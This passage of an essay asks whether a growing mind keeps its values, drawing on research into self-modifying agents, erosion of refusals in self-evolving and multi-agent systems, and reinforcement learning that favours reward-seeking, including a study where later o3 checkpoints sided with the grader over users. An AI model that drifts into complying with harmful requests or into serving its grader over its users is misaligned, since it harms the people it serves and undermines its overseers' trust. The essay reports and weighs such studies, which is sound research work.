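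A network of fixed size can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. In an early version of the study, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on one of the first tasks to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a far simpler network achieves. As networks lose plasticity, many of their units become inactive and the rest do increasingly similar things.

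Dohare kept the networks able to learn by repeatedly resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to fresh starting values. This could erase memories that a mind wants to keep, because a unit that matters only for a rarely used memory may look useless by this standard. If Marta seldom thought about the harbour wall, her memory of it might be among the first to go. Mallik and colleagues shrink the inherited weights, which also helps to preserve plasticity and also works by weakening what the old model passed on.

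Enlargement is a gentler remedy because it adds fresh units without removing old ones. But a model can become hard to change before it is enlarged. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) finds that the benefit of reusing a model levels off if its original training went on too long. Wang and colleagues found that more training before enlargement led to a better enlarged model. The two results are compatible because extra training can keep helping by smaller and smaller amounts. They suggest that Marta could benefit less from her first enlargement if she waited a few centuries.

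### Agents that rewrite their own code

In all these experiments, people decided when and how the network would grow. Some newer systems change themselves. They are agents, programs that carry out tasks using a language model and three kinds of stored material: instructions, memories and tools. They can edit any of the three, and some also retrain the model.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests changes to its own code instead of proving that they are improvements, as the theoretical Gödel machine does. In each round, the system picks agents from an archive, and each edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agents on programming tasks. Those that can still edit code join the archive, even if they score worse than their parents, because one of their descendants may perform well. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on a set of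 real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

The ability to edit code lasted in every surviving line because the system discarded any agent that lost it. Other features, including the language model, the tests, and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, lasted because nothing in the system could change them. The experiment shows that an agent's tools and working methods can change a great deal while its abilities improve, but it left most of what might count as the agent's mind unchanged.

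Later systems changed how the search works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how productive all its descendants are, so a mediocre agent with excellent descendants could rank above an excellent one whose descendants fail. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Like Marta's rule for accepting changes, that procedure stays the same only as long as the agents don't edit it.

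### Whether an agent's values last

Programming scores are a poor measure of an agent's values. A better measure is whether the agent still refuses harmful requests, as its developers trained it to. Refusals are only behaviour, but researchers can count them before and after an agent changes itself.

Safety turns out to be fragile in agents that modify themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists four sources of such losses: changes to a model's weights, the memories an agent accumulates, the tools it makes and the way it organises its work.

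*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tracked agents in a simulated household for hundreds of steps as they stored memories of harmless tasks and drew on them later. Every 20 steps, the researchers measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate rose sharply at first and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

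A plausible explanation is that a memory full of completed tasks contains many examples of doing what someone asked and few of refusing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* similarly suggests that agents rely too much on past experience without reflecting on it. If so, Marta's honesty could weaken without any experience that taught her to lie, perhaps after a few centuries in which tact was always welcome and she never needed to be blunt.

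These studies don't fully establish that self-modification caused the failures. *SEABench* (2026) points out that earlier work compared agents that had changed themselves with agents that had not, but did not trace particular failures to particular changes. Some failures could have been due to chance or other causes. SEABench is a set of tests meant to trace failures to particular changes in agents that revise their own memories, skills and instructions over long periods.

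A rule can also lose its influence while its wording stays the same. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes groups of agents that talk only to one another. Some at first refused dangerous instructions because of the rules they had been given, but later went along with them as "academic exploration". The paper's explanation is that a growing conversation dilutes the original rules. Part of the evidence is selected conversations, and the claim that such decline is inevitable rests on a loose analogy with entropy. By contrast, Marta's rule against lying could take up a tiny share of her memory and still govern everything she said. Whether a small rule keeps its influence seems to depend on how the mind consults it.

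Rewriting can also erode knowledge. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrote how-to documents by experts, called skills, with no tasks or feedback to guide them. After thirty rounds, agents that used the documents scored an average of 15 points lower on the SkillsBench benchmark. Every model did worse on every benchmark.

Chen also had each model write about the same topics without seeing the experts' documents. Rewriting made the experts' documents more like what the model would have written on its own, and the knowledge that only the expert had supplied disappeared first. Restoring that knowledge recovered much of the lost performance. Marking it in the text, without changing any words, raised scores by 4.8 points on average.

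Levin noted that recalling a memory changes it, and Chen's results suggest that the change makes it more typical. If Marta retold her childhood in her own words every century, her fall from the harbour wall might become a typical childhood accident, without the details specific to her. She could guard against this by marking those details before she starts.

### Why some traits spread during training

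Traits can also spread or disappear because of what training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses how this can lead a model to stop using other strategies.

A strategy can disappear even if it works as well as it always did. Suppose a model uses a new approach in 1 per cent of its attempts and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while its usual approach succeeds 50 per cent of the time. In the simplest model of selection, the odds of using the new approach grow by a fifth each round. The new approach becomes the more common one after 26 rounds, and after 50 the old approach is down to about 1 per cent of attempts, even though it still succeeds half the time.

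*Physics of RL* also considers the effects of practice and transfer. A model improves fastest at whatever it does most often, so its usual approach may become as good as a new one before the new one spreads. This gives traits that are already common an advantage, which Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer". But practice on one kind of task may also help with others. If training includes a hundred kinds of task, all of them reinforce a habit that helps in every kind, while only one reinforces a trick that works in that kind alone. More varied training should therefore favour general habits.

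Among general habits, *Physics of RL* focuses most on reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to get a high score. The post presents its equations as a toy model and says several of their assumptions are unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about the score never helps a model that does think about the score.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues give a more formal account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their Trait Selection Decomposition quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

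There is some evidence that a model can become more reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model, but did not find it. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this trait, and nobody yet knows exactly why the results differed.

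If minds that learn from experience follow the same pattern, a long and varied life should favour traits that help in nearly every situation. Marta's honesty matters whenever she deals with people, so it has more chances to help her than her ear for a badly fitted soundpost. But being useful protects a trait only while nothing else works better. If a greater Marta found that true but misleading statements usually got her what she wanted, her honesty could fade, just as the approach that still worked half the time did.

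### From short runs to endless growth

Experiments of thirty or even eight hundred rounds are very weak evidence about an endless series. Suppose a trait survives all thirty rounds of an experiment, and its chance of disappearing is the same in each. That chance could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, because a trait with that risk survives thirty rounds one time in twenty. At that risk, its chance of surviving a thousand rounds would be less than one in 10^43. Surviving eight hundred rounds would lower the highest plausible risk to about 0.4 per cent a round, but even that risk makes eventual loss certain if it never falls.

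Most of these experiments also enlarged a model only once, by a factor of two to four, while Marta's abilities grow a thousandfold in ten centuries. Some of the losses may be worse than a person would suffer. Lok switched a model's training from encyclopedia articles to other material and never switched back, whereas Marta could keep practising her old skills. The models that rewrote experts' documents had no way to detect that the documents were getting worse.

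It is harder to say whether results about behaviour apply to a person. Copying a unit works because researchers can read every weight in a network and set it to any value, which nobody can do with a brain. For someone who thinks a mind is the pattern of what it does, a network that gives exactly the same answers after tripling in size is good evidence that growth need not change a mind. Someone who agrees with Olson that a person is an animal would reply that the experiment is about a program's outputs and doesn't show what happens to a living thing when it grows.

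Even so, Marta could use the method. She could make sure each enlargement had no effect at first, check that she still thought and acted as before, and only then start using her new abilities. If she later found that she had become less honest, she would know that the enlargement alone had not caused it, and could look for the cause in what she had learned since.
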